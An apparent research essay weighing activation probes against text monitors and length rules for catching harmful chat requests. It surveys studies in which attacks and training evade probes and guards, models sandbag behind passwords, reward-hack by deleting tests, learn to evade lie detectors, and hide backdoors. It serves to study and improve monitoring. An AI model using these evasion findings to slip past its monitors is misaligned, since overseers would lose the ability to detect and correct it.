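The plain probe did better than both guards against ordinary AutoDAN but worse than both against the adaptive version, where it caught only 7 percent of harmful responses. Aremu and colleagues explain that a newly trained probe tends to learn the same direction in the activations as the deployed one, so an attack that evades one usually evades the other. Because the attacker changed only the text, this result is strong evidence against the general premise that internal signals survive such attacks.

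The comparison with the guards is somewhat unfair to the probe, however. Practising on the smaller Qwen3Guard didn't help the attacker against either deployed guard, and both missed slightly fewer responses than before. But both deployed guards are public, so a real attacker could download them and keep only the attacks that evaded an exact copy. Those attacks would transfer perfectly, as Aremu and colleagues note. The guards' figures of 79 and 85 percent therefore understate what a determined attacker could do.

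An outsider needs activations to train a stand-in probe. These are easy to get if the service runs an open model, but not if the developer keeps the weights private. The 93 percent figure therefore applies most directly to services built on open models. Aremu and colleagues did not test the plain probe against attacks developed on a different model, so it's unclear how much keeping the weights private would help. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) found that a high-stakes probe with a mean AUROC of 0.91 on unfamiliar data still made frequent errors when a capable language model attacked it with feedback.

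The activation watermark is Aremu and colleagues' own proposal, and their tests of the other monitors serve partly to show its advantages. It works as follows:

1. The provider uses a secret key to choose a random direction w in the space of activations.
2. It fine-tunes the model so that the activations h point towards w during harmful responses and away from w during harmless ones. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.
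3. When the model responds to a user, the provider computes the similarity (h · w) / (|h| |w|) for each token. It averages the results, with more weight on later tokens, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

An attacker can copy the whole procedure except for the key. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a response that avoids one may still point towards the other. In the tests, attacks developed against one key evaded another between 24 and 59 percent of the time, with a mean of 37 percent. Developing attacks against four keys at once didn't help, as only 16 of 1,000 candidates evaded all four, and 6 of those 16 evaded a fifth.

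The watermarking that provides this protection lowered the model's scores by up to 2.2 percentage points on seven standard benchmarks. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the deployed detector. Their evidence comes from particular attacks, and language models judged which responses were harmful.

The provider trains this signal into the model, so the watermark's success doesn't show that the signals a probe ordinarily finds are hard to change. Aremu and colleagues say the method in effect transfers a text monitor's classifications into the activations. The plain probe used the same training data and layers, so much of the watermark's advantage over it under adaptive attack probably comes from the secret key. If so, the plain probe failed largely because an outsider could copy it, and reading internal signals gave it little protection.

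Kramár and colleagues' research on probes informed the ones that Google has deployed to detect misuse of Gemini, but the researchers say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

### Probes beside a text monitor

A probe that fails on its own could still be useful if another monitor catches what it misses. Kramár and colleagues tested this by using the selected probe to decide which requests a prompted Gemini model should judge. Requests with low probe scores pass, those with high scores raise an alarm, and those in between go to Gemini. Sending 8 percent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone. A combination could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

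These results show a saving more clearly than a gain in robustness. The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a combination can score better without catching more attacks. The uncertainty ranges are also wide, and most overlap.

Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar improvement when a probe screened requests for a stronger classifier, and they attribute it to uncorrelated errors. As an invented example, suppose the classifier alone would flag 95 of 100 harmful requests and 100 of 10,000 harmless ones. If the probe first clears 2 of those 95 harmful requests and 50 of those 100 harmless ones, the classifier flags 93 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. The team can then lower the classifier's threshold and may catch more harmful requests than before with the same number of false alarms. This advantage disappears if an attacker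 can reliably get a low probe score, a weakness of screening that Cunningham and colleagues warn about.

A team could avoid that weakness by running both monitors on everything, which would take more compute. Aremu and colleagues don't report whether the monitors missed the same responses, so their figures don't show how much this would help. On the Multilingual attacks, Qwen3Guard missed 39 percent and the plain probe 62 percent. Together they could miss anywhere from 1 to 39 percent, or about 24 percent if their misses were independent. The false-alarm rate could also rise to 2 percent. The attacks in the adaptive test were developed against the probe, and the test doesn't show how many of them a guard would have caught. A second monitor might, however, catch an evader who knows about only the first.

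### What comparisons with text monitors leave open

Most of these studies compare probes with strong text monitors, not with length or keywords. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) does the same, and in its preliminary tests, probes outperformed small guard models and three general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o mini. Such comparisons help a developer choose between a probe and a text monitor, but the chat team is deciding whether a probe adds anything to a length rule.

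A probe can perform worse than a text monitor and still be much better than a surface baseline. Guan and colleagues tested four probes and two text monitors on responses from Qwen2.5-32B, with no attempt at evasion. The probes had AUROCs of 0.965 to 0.982, and the text monitors reached 0.995 and 0.996. One probe and the fine-tuned text monitor both caught 92.8 percent of harmful responses at thresholds meant to give 1 percent false alarms, but the probe's actual false-alarm rate was 6.8 percent and the text monitor's was 0.2 percent. The probes took far less compute to run. An outsider who could fool a word count might still find them hard to evade, but the study doesn't test this.

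A probe that beats a text monitor under attack may not beat a word count under the same attack, because text monitors can do worse than simple rules. Llama Guard ranked responses worse than chance on two of the four jailbreak families, so random scores would have given a higher AUROC. In Ivanova and colleagues' tasks, TF-IDF sometimes beat GPT-5.2.

The premise is that internal signals are harder to change than surface cues. None of the attack studies here tests this by starting with a probe and a surface baseline that tie on a benchmark, then measuring both under the same attack. They show how often probes fail, but not how often a surface baseline would have failed on the same attacks. Kumar included a surface baseline, but it was already at chance on plain text. Cue-removal tests compare probes with word counts more directly, though without an attacker.

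The missing comparison could show that even a weak probe is worth keeping, or that a fairly strong one is redundant. In the chat team's earlier example, both monitors catch 90 percent of unaltered harmful requests, and adding the probe lowers that to 85 percent. Suppose an attack completely defeats the length rule, and the probe running beside it catches attacked requests at the rate at which Aremu and colleagues' plain probe caught harmful responses. Adding the probe would then catch more harmful requests overall if at least 7 percent of them were attacks like Jailbroken. The share would have to be about 26 percent for attacks like DeepInception and about 42 percent for the adaptive version of AutoDAN. These shares would be higher if the length rule still caught some of the attacked requests, because the probe would add less.

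## When the monitored model itself adapts

The premise that internal signals are hard to change could hold for outsiders, who control only the text, but fail under further training, which directly changes the activations of the chat team's model.

Suppose the model gives response x before training and response y afterwards. Let f(x) be the activations that the original model computes for x, g(y) those that the trained model computes for y, and p the probe's score. The change in the score is

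p(g(y)) − p(f(x)) = [p(f(y)) − p(f(x))] + [p(g(y)) − p(f(y))]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the new wording alone, measured on the original model. An outsider can sometimes produce this effect. The right-hand bracket is the change in the score for the same wording, which only training can produce. If x scores 0.9 and y scores 0.7 on the original model, and y scores 0.3 on the trained one, then wording accounts for 0.2 of the drop and the changed activations for 0.4.

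A word count depends only on the text, so its right-hand bracket is always zero. Training can therefore evade a probe in one more way than it can evade a surface baseline. The probe's supporters expect the opposite of outsiders, who they think will find the probe harder to evade.

FAR.AI's essay *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* mentions early results that suggest promising robustness under adversarial pressure. But *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) reports that models trained against a fixed probe learned to evade it, though their success depended on the type of probe.

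Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training also poorly predicts its performance during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could also earn the reward by cheating, and penalised it whenever a monitor raised an alarm. When the monitor was a probe, the model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already missed. The model's activations for the same text shifted only after cheating had become common.

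Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Versions with 70 and 90 percent accuracy restrained cheating at least as well as a real probe and a real text monitor of equal or higher accuracy, probably because random errors contain no pattern for the model to learn. They estimate that with the 90 percent version, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. They tested no surface baselines, but a length rule's errors follow a very simple pattern, so a model could presumably learn to exploit them quickly.

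### An audit for deliberate underperformance

A model may also have changed before anyone runs a monitor on it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a contest run by the UK government's AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and the AI developer Anthropic. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which could lead a developer to release a model with fewer safeguards than its real abilities require.

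A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. These two did at least 10 percentage points better on some task when the prompt contained a password, which proved they had the ability they were concealing. The other three were benign, although the red team gave two of them odd but harmless habits. A blue team of the same size had to decide which models sandbagged and on which tasks.

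The blue team had the models' weights, all the transcripts and a smaller model it knew was benign. It did not know the passwords or how the red team had trained the models, and the rules barred it from comparing the five models with one another. The red team could train its models against black-box methods, which examine only what a model writes, but not against probes. This restriction simulated a developer who keeps probes out of training. Like a secret key in activation monitoring, it kept the evader from optimizing against the monitor.

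The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could not train the models, and another 80 in the second, when it could train them. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one task | 93% | 49% |
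| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to assign at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging to every sandbagging model and at most 50 percent to every benign one, so it probably exaggerated some of its estimates. It still did badly in the first phase, when it was right only about Oak and recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

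The team relied mainly on reading transcripts and on trying different prompts to see whether performance improved. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an honest but weaker model, and some benign models improved more than Cedar did when the prompt changed. Yew was a copy of the trusted model, altered only to look larger, but the team treated its ordinary failures as suspicious because they expected more from a larger model.

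The probes did better on Cedar. The blue team had trained them on true and false statements that followed an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. Across many tasks, their scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for ordinary conversations or the trusted model. After the game, the researchers found that Cedar's scores were also higher without the password than when the password unlocked it, even after controlling for whether its answers were correct. Puzzlingly, the scores at tic-tac-toe tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

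Cedar's transcript does not show whether its mistakes were deliberate, because a weaker model could have made the same ones honestly. Cedar is therefore better evidence for internal signals than most of the benchmarks described so far. A word count would presumably have failed on Cedar too, although the game didn't include one.

The blue team nevertheless gave the probes little weight. Harmless habits set off false alarms on Baobab and Oak, and the team could see the cause but couldn't reliably correct for it. Maple's scores looked high next to the team's small comparison set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set. On Oak, the probes scored no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. The team avoided being misled by Oak's probes only because it had tested whether the scores rose when it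 asked each model to underperform.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, whose method the blue team largely followed, reports benchmark AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for this kind of probe, and detection rates of 95 to 99 percent with a 1 percent false-alarm rate on unrelated conversations. It still calls such probes insufficient as a robust defence. One reason, shown in the game, is that a team may ignore both true and false alarms if it can't tell them apart.

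The team identified Cedar in the second phase by training it on a single correct answer, which restored its hidden ability. The same training sometimes improved benign models too. The final score was two correct out of five. With one blue team and so few models, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often any of these methods would work.

### Training with a lie detector

A developer could instead use a probe to decide which training examples deserve careful checking. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested this approach:

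1. They trained a linear probe on the original model's activations to distinguish truthful responses from deceptive ones.
2. The probe scored pairs of responses to the same question, one truthful and one deceptive.
3. A simulated expert, who preferred the truth, judged the responses that the probe flagged. A simulated cheap labeller, who tended to prefer a successful lie, judged the rest.
4. Their preferences trained a reward model, which then trained the language model.

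A truthful response earned a reward of 1, an unflagged lie 2 and a flagged lie −1. The probability that the lie won its comparison was

e^R(lie) / (e^R(lie) + e^R(truth))

An unflagged lie beats the truth in about 73 percent of comparisons, and a flagged lie in about 12 percent. If the probe detects a share d of the lies, a lie wins in 0.12d + 0.73(1 − d) of the comparisons, which is 36 percent at d = 0.6 and 13 percent at d = 0.99. The truth therefore usually wins at both detection rates. But 40 of every 100 lies go unflagged at the lower rate, compared with one at the higher rate. Unflagged lies are mostly rewarded, so at the lower rate the reward model has many more examples from which to learn what such lies have in common.

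With a detection rate of 99 percent in training, 34 percent of responses from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters were deceptive and unflagged after training, compared with 14 percent for one with 405 billion. Rejecting every flagged response without using the expert gave similar results. At lower detection rates, the improvement with model size was less reliable.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that probes alone become more effective as models grow. Before any of this training, the smallest models gave deceptive responses about 80 percent of the time and the largest less than 20 percent. The paper's analysis links the final rate of undetected deception to the rate before the last stage of training. The 405-billion-parameter model had only one run, and GPT-4o's judgments of the responses matched human labels 86 percent of the time.

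*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), an earlier study of the same approach, shows that the outcome can be much worse. Some models evaded the detector and were deceptive more than 85 percent of the time. Models became honest if the detection rate was high enough, or if training kept them close enough to their starting point.

High detection rates also produce many false alarms when the probe's training data differ from the data it classifies. A probe trained on a different dataset had a false-alarm rate above 30 percent on Qwen models at 90 percent detection, and roughly 50 percent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 99 percent detection.

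Hollinsworth and colleagues used only probes as detectors. Their detector affected training only through the responses it flagged, so a word count that flagged the same responses would have had the same effect. Whether a probe is redundant here depends on which lies each monitor misses and how easily the model can learn to tell lies of that kind.

### Prompted and spontaneous lies

Most of the lies in the training study came from prompts that told the model to deceive. A few were spontaneous, meaning the model lied without such an instruction. The probe was far better at detecting the prompted lies.

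To compare prompted and spontaneous lies fairly, the researchers used a paired AUC, the probability that a lie scores higher than the truthful response to the same question. It was 0.90 to 1.00 for prompted lies and 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous ones. At the threshold in use, the probe flagged 9 percent of spontaneous lies by the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 percent by the 70-billion-parameter model.

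The overall AUROCs, 0.94 and 0.98, barely reflect this weakness, because spontaneous lies made up only 9 percent of the deceptive responses for the smaller model and 4 percent for the larger. Suppose a probe ranks every prompted lie above every truthful response but does no better than chance on spontaneous lies. If 4 percent of the lies are spontaneous, its AUROC is

0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98

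If users meet only spontaneous lies, it is 0.5.

A benchmark built from prompted lies can mislead about whether a probe adds anything to a simple baseline, as well as about how accurate each one is. Lies told on instruction may be blunter and share more of their wording, which would help a word-count baseline as much as a probe. If the two tie on these lies, the probe could still be better on spontaneous ones, or both could be useless. A model that has learned to deceive through training needs no instruction, so spontaneous lies are probably the better guide to how well a monitor will work on it.

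However, the labels may explain part of the gap. Many of the missed lies relied on omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact. In one case, a religious leader asked a shipping company's AI how well it protected donated goods. The response labelled deceptive admitted, in nearly the same words as the truthful one, that explosives had passed through undetected. The probe gave both a score of 0.09. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't consider the gap strong evidence that the detector is broken. A comparison with equally subtle prompted lies would show how much of the gap remains.

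*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) suggests that the choice of training examples matters too. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were nearly perfect on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous deception, and those meant to identify the type of deception were no better than chance. Training on spontaneous lies may therefore be preferable, but they are scarce, making up only 122 of the 70-billion-parameter model's 2,928 deceptive test responses. Cedar is a partial exception to the weaker transfer from instructed deception, since probes trained on instructed dishonesty gave it high scores although no prompt told it to underperform.

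### Several detectors and refitted probes

If training can hide a signal from one detector, a developer might use several that respond to different properties. Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, combined four detectors. All of them learn what a model's internal patterns look like on harmless inputs and flag unusual ones. Two compress and rebuild each pattern and measure the error, and another measures distance along the main directions in which harmless patterns vary. The fourth uses the Mahalanobis distance,

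D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where h is the pattern, μ is the harmless average and Σ records how the numbers in harmless patterns vary together. Two high values may be ordinary if they usually occur together, and unusual if they don't.

The researchers tested five models with backdoors, in which a particular phrase in the prompt triggers harmful behaviour. On one dataset, the combination's average accuracy fell from 98.9 to 89.8 percent after the models were trained to hide the backdoor. Llama-3 had the largest drop, from 100 to 69.1 percent. But hiding the signal from some detectors could expose it to others. On Llama-3, the accuracy of the detector based on main directions rose from 33.6 to 100 percent.

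The combination raises an alarm if any of its four detectors does, so false alarms add up. If each detector independently flags 1 percent of harmless cases, together they flag 3.9 percent. For a second dataset, the threshold is only half a standard deviation above the harmless average. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, each detector would then flag about 31 percent of harmless cases, far too many for a chat service. The paper also reports accuracy on this dataset inconsistently, as 79 to 86 percent in its results but below 38 percent for every method in its limitations section.

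The evasion training targeted either the general difference between harmful and harmless patterns or one type of detector, so these results don't show how the combination would withstand training against all four. They also don't show an advantage over surface baselines, because a keyword rule that matched the trigger phrase would catch every case. The detectors may be responding to the phrase and not to the harm.

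Another defence is to retrain the probe on the changed model. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on responses from three earlier runs in which their model had learned to cheat. When they repeated those runs with the probe as monitor, cheating never took hold and the activations did not drift. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the problems, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its score for the same text fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was similar (0.24) with a probe trained on unrelated data. A retrained probe can therefore start to go out of date during the next training run.

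Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this drift by running the probe on the original model's activations for the trained model's responses. This makes the right-hand bracket in the equation zero, so training can evade the probe only by changing the wording of the responses. When they instead refitted the probe to the trained model, the rate of undetected deception hardly changed, which suggests that an outdated probe was not why lies went undetected. A chat team could also keep a copy of its original model, but it would have to run that copy on every response, whereas a probe on the deployed model needs almost no extra compute.

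Refitting also requires labelled examples of the changed model's bad behaviour. *Did you lie?* (2026) and *Telling FIBS* (2026) both train a new probe for each modified model they test. One uses a model's answers about which country a famous city is in, and the other uses 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. *Telling FIBS* compares the two methods using only lies where the model's written reasoning reveals its hidden goal. A text monitor could catch these lies by reading the reasoning, so the comparison provides little evidence about what a probe would add to such a monitor.

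### Hidden states and changed states

A probe can also stop triggering because the state it detects no longer exists. Suppose training rewards a coding assistant for deleting tests that its program fails, and a probe checks whether the model represents its actions as cheating. After training, the assistant deletes tests without triggering the probe. The model may still represent the deletion as cheating in a form that the probe misses, or it may now represent the deletion as a normal part of the job.

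| | Before training | State hidden | State changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents the deletion as cheating | Yes | Yes | No |
| The original probe raises an alarm | Yes | No | No |
| An ideal refitted probe raises an alarm | Yes | Yes | No |
| The transcript shows the deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Refitting the probe can help only if the model still represents the deletion as cheating. But a new probe trained on labelled deletions might just learn to recognise deletions, whether or not the model represents them as cheating. It would be better to train the probe on other kinds of cheating and then test whether it responds to deletions. If it doesn't, the model may no longer represent them as cheating, or the probe may have failed to generalise.

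It is difficult to establish what a model represents without relying on the probe under test. In the auditing game, the password made this possible by showing that the sandbagging models had kept their abilities, but beliefs have no such password. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that if researchers train a belief into a model and then train the model not to reveal it, they can no longer confirm the belief by asking. The paper suggests using beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may give different advice even if it won't state the belief.

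A changed reading doesn't prove a changed belief either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers repeatedly measured what secret value a model had in mind. Because the measurements drifted, they concluded that the model's belief was changing. The paper argues that the model may never have settled on a value, in which case each measurement showed only what the model favoured at that moment.

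If the coding assistant's state really has changed, a probe for cheating adds nothing, however well the team refits it. A text monitor with its own standard of acceptable behaviour could still flag the deletion of the tests. So could a keyword rule for the delete command, provided the assistant has no other way to remove them.

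## What evidence would settle the question

To decide whether to keep its probe, the chat team could attack the probe and the length rule under the same conditions and count what each still catches. Published studies cover separate parts of this test, on different monitors and tasks.

### One experiment

The team needs labelled harmful and harmless requests, a closed test environment, and people or language models to act as evaders. The experiment then has seven steps:

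1. Find a probe and a surface baseline that tie on a benchmark by all four measures of redundancy: AUROC, individual errors, marginal detection and information beyond the baseline.
2. Set the thresholds on harmless requests that neither monitor has seen. The baseline alone and the pair together should have the same total false-alarm rate. Leave the thresholds unchanged from then on.
3. Divide the harmful requests at random into four groups and have evaders rewrite them. The evaders know nothing about the monitors in the first group, target the baseline in the second, the probe in the third, and both in the fourth. Every group gets the same number of attempts per request, and groups with a target get the same kind of feedback about it.
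4. Ask judges who don't know the group or the monitors' scores whether the model's answer is still about as harmful as its answer to the original request. Count only the attempts that pass, and record how many fail.
5. Have the same evaders rewrite harmless requests in the same ways, and measure the false alarms.
6. Report the marginal detection in each group at the fixed total false-alarm rate, and the number of attempts that each successful evasion took.
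7. Repeat the experiment with a text monitor in the probe's place, fine-tuned on the probe's training data.

For the first step, the team should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and accept a tie only if the uncertainty ranges exclude a difference of that size. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a large difference can go undetected on a small benchmark. The team should also test several copies of the probe, since copies that score equally on a benchmark can behave differently elsewhere.

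*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) shows why the judges are necessary. The researchers trained small open models to fail maths problems whenever the prompt contained an audit marker. They then tested whether a classifier that used only surface cues, such as answer length and hedging phrases, could tell answers to marked prompts from answers to unmarked ones. A red team that knew these cues revised the models twice to remove them. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.560, while the marker still cut accuracy from 42.5 to 2.5 percent. When the researchers repeated the final version with eight new random seeds, the classifier missed all eight models. But in one of them the marker reduced accuracy by only 4 percentage points, so there was almost nothing to detect, and counting that model as an evasion would have made the classifier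 look worse than it was.

The judges should also grade the answers, because a disguise can make an answer worse without ruining it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this effect in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), testing two kinds of disguise on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly without a disguise, 49 percent with one kind and 32.3 percent with the other. In their red-teaming, an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

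The rewritten harmless requests help identify a probe that appears to withstand evasion but is detecting something else. In the experiment by Soopal and colleagues, a probe still separated the underperforming models from the original model perfectly after the red team had removed the surface cues. But it also flagged at least 99 percent of examples from models that had received similar training without learning to underperform, so it was detecting the extra training. The chat team's probe might similarly learn to detect the style of a rewriting tool, and it would then flag everyone who used the tool for harmless purposes.

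### Measuring the cost of evasion

Let h be the share of attempts that keep the harm, and e the share of those that evade every monitor in use. The average number of attempts per success is then

1 / (h × e)

Suppose that when evaders target the baseline alone, 80 percent of their attempts remain harmful and half of those evade it. They then need 2.5 attempts per success on average. If, when they target both monitors, only 40 percent of attempts remain harmful and 5 percent of those evade both, they need 50.

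Red-teamers may succeed too rarely to allow a precise comparison between systems. In tests by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, they found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to one system and 2 in 226,000 queries to a newer one. The newer system's rate is about half as high, but if the two were equally hard to beat and each discovery were independent, a result at least this favourable to the newer system would still occur about one time in four.

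The result also depends on who tries to evade the monitor. For a later system, participants in a paid red-teaming programme found no single method that obtained fully detailed answers to all the target questions. Experts outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The chat team should therefore give its evaders as much information as a well-informed outsider could get. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences against jailbreaks, similarly uses attackers who know the defence they face, and it identifies the one defence for which such an attack was beyond its budget.

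### What each result would mean

The table gives invented results for three probes that all tie with the same baseline on the benchmark.

| Marginal detection when evaders target only the baseline | Attempts to evade the baseline | Attempts to evade both | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 3 | Redundancy carries over to the attack |
| 60% | 3 | 6 | The probe helps only against people unaware of it |
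| 60% | 3 | 150 | The probe has lasting value |

The first probe fails along with the baseline, even though nobody targeted the probe. The team can drop it, although a different probe on the same activations might do better.

The second probe catches most requests that evade the baseline, but an evader who knows about it needs only three more attempts to evade both. It may still be worth running until someone publishes a disguise that evades both, since many people copy someone else's disguise without testing it against a monitor.

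An evader needs 50 times as many attempts to also defeat the third probe. The same conclusion would follow if evading both took few attempts but left the answers useless. Even so, the team should repeat the test when better rewriting tools appear, because they could make evasion easier.

The group that targets only the probe helps explain the other results. If the probe is easy to evade alone but the pair is hard to evade, changes that fool the probe probably trigger the baseline. The team still needs the group that targets both, because testing one target at a time can make the pair seem much safer than it is. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that attacks on one safety classifier rarely carried over to a related one (2 of 28 eligible cases), but attacks designed for both brought both scores below 0.5 on 55 percent of prompts,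 and on 46 percent of the prompts that both classifiers had initially scored as unsafe.

If the text monitor does as well as the probe in all four groups, whatever lasting value the probe has doesn't come from reading internal signals. The probe could still be the better choice because it takes less compute. If a retrained word-count classifier also does as well, lower compute is no longer a reason to choose the probe.

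Real results may fall between these cases. Suppose the attack completely defeats the baseline. By the earlier break-even calculation, if the pair catches 10 percent of attacked requests, the probe is worth adding when attacks make up more than 33 percent of all harmful requests. If the pair catches 30 percent, that threshold falls to 14 percent. The experiment should therefore be large enough to distinguish these two detection rates.

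### High AUROC, few detections

Fixing the false-alarm rate matters because it can change which monitors look redundant. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao tested this on four tasks. The first was to recognise high-stakes inputs, using the benchmark of McKenzie and colleagues. The other three were to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, whether an agent would obey an instruction planted in a tool's output, and whether a web-browsing agent would fail at its task.

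For each task, Gao compared three monitors: a baseline that used only observable information, a probe, and a joint monitor that combined the two. The baseline for high-stakes inputs used only words. The other baselines also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, so they were considerably stronger than surface baselines. Gao set the thresholds on separate harmless cases, with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate would not exceed 5 or 10 percent, then applied them to test data. The table gives detection rates, with the actual false-alarm rates in brackets.

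| Task | Monitor | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Baseline | 0.940 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
| High-stakes inputs | Probe | 0.945 | 50% (1.0%) | 65% (2.0%) |
| High-stakes inputs | Joint | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | Baseline | 0.899 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
| Refusals | Probe | 0.934 | 72% (1.8%) | 78% (8.7%) |
| Refusals | Joint | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
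| Planted instructions | Baseline | 0.786 | 5% (2.7%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| Planted instructions | Probe on the last token | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
| Planted instructions | Joint | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| Planted instructions | Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 11% (0%) |

The joint monitors for high-stakes inputs and refusals have AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but at the 5 percent budget they detect only 64 and 72 percent of cases. Neither meets Gao's requirement of 80 percent detection at both budgets, though the paper doesn't present that standard as universal.

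On high-stakes inputs, adding the probe to the baseline raises detection by 26 percentage points at the 5 percent budget, with a 95 percent interval of 15 to 43. At the 10 percent budget the gain is only 8 points, and its interval of −2 to 22 includes zero. Whether the probe looks useful or redundant could therefore depend on the budget.

Of the 969 test requests behind the refusal results, 207 also appeared in the training data. On the remaining 762, the joint monitor still beat the baseline, by 8 points at the 5 percent budget and 3 points at the 10 percent budget.

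The most striking failure came on the planted instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the monitor, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. The probe that averaged over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.922 when Gao ranked single attempts, but at the 5 percent false-alarm budget it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Gao had required at least 40 such cases and so labels the evidence insufficient. With 0 out of 38 caught, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 9 percent.

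The other three monitors on this task exceeded the 10 percent false-alarm limit their thresholds were meant to enforce. The rate was 18.7 percent for the last-token probe (14 of 75 cases) and 20.0 percent for the baseline and the joint monitor. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, the probe would have raised 14 or more false alarms only about 0.2 percent of the time, so the two sets evidently differed. The baseline exceeded the limit too, so reading activations wasn't the cause. The chat team should measure false alarms again on new harmless requests, because a carefully chosen threshold doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate in use.

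An overall rate can also hide the fact that most alarms come from one group of tasks. At the 5 percent budget, every detection and false alarm on planted instructions came from simulated tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The baseline's false-alarm rate was 14.3 percent on those tasks but 2.7 percent overall.

Choosing monitors by AUROC can favour one that performs worse at the false-alarm budget in use. When Gao retrained the refusal probe to do well at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 percent budget, detection rose from 78 to 81 percent and false alarms fell from 8.7 to 6.7 percent. Gao had already seen the test results and treats this finding as exploratory. A similar attempt for the 5 percent budget reduced detection from 72 to 57 percent.

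None of the four tasks includes an evader who targets a monitor, so the study shows how to count alarms in the chat team's experiment but doesn't predict its result.

### How many harmless cases the test needs

For the browser task, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases with which to set a threshold. That was too few for either false-alarm budget, so the monitors raised no alarms, even though the probe had an AUROC of 0.874. Their false-alarm rate of zero was therefore meaningless.

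The minimum number follows from a short calculation. Suppose the chat team sets its threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless requests, and flags only requests that score higher. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if none of the m requests came from the highest-scoring fraction α of all harmless requests. Each request avoids that fraction with probability 1 − α, so all m avoid it with probability (1 − α)^m. If the team accepts a risk δ of setting the threshold too low, it needs

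(1 − α)^m ≤ δ

and therefore

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

(The inequality reverses because log(1 − α) is negative.) For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05.

| Maximum false-alarm rate | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With the minimum number of harmless cases, the team can guarantee the false-alarm limit only by setting a very strict threshold. Gao had 69 harmless cases for high-stakes inputs and had to use the highest score as the threshold for the 5 percent budget. Such a threshold gives an average false-alarm rate of 1 in 70, or 1.4 percent, so the monitors used only a small part of their budget and probably missed cases they could have caught. With 372 harmless cases for refusals, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score. More cases wouldn't have helped much there, because dropping the confidence requirement loosened the threshold but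 raised the probe's detection only from 72 to 75 percent.

The chat team has to apply this calculation to the pair as a whole, for instance by combining the two scores into one and setting a single threshold.

It must also decide what counts as one case. If a monitor checks each of ten messages in a harmless conversation, and each check independently has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

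1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 0.401

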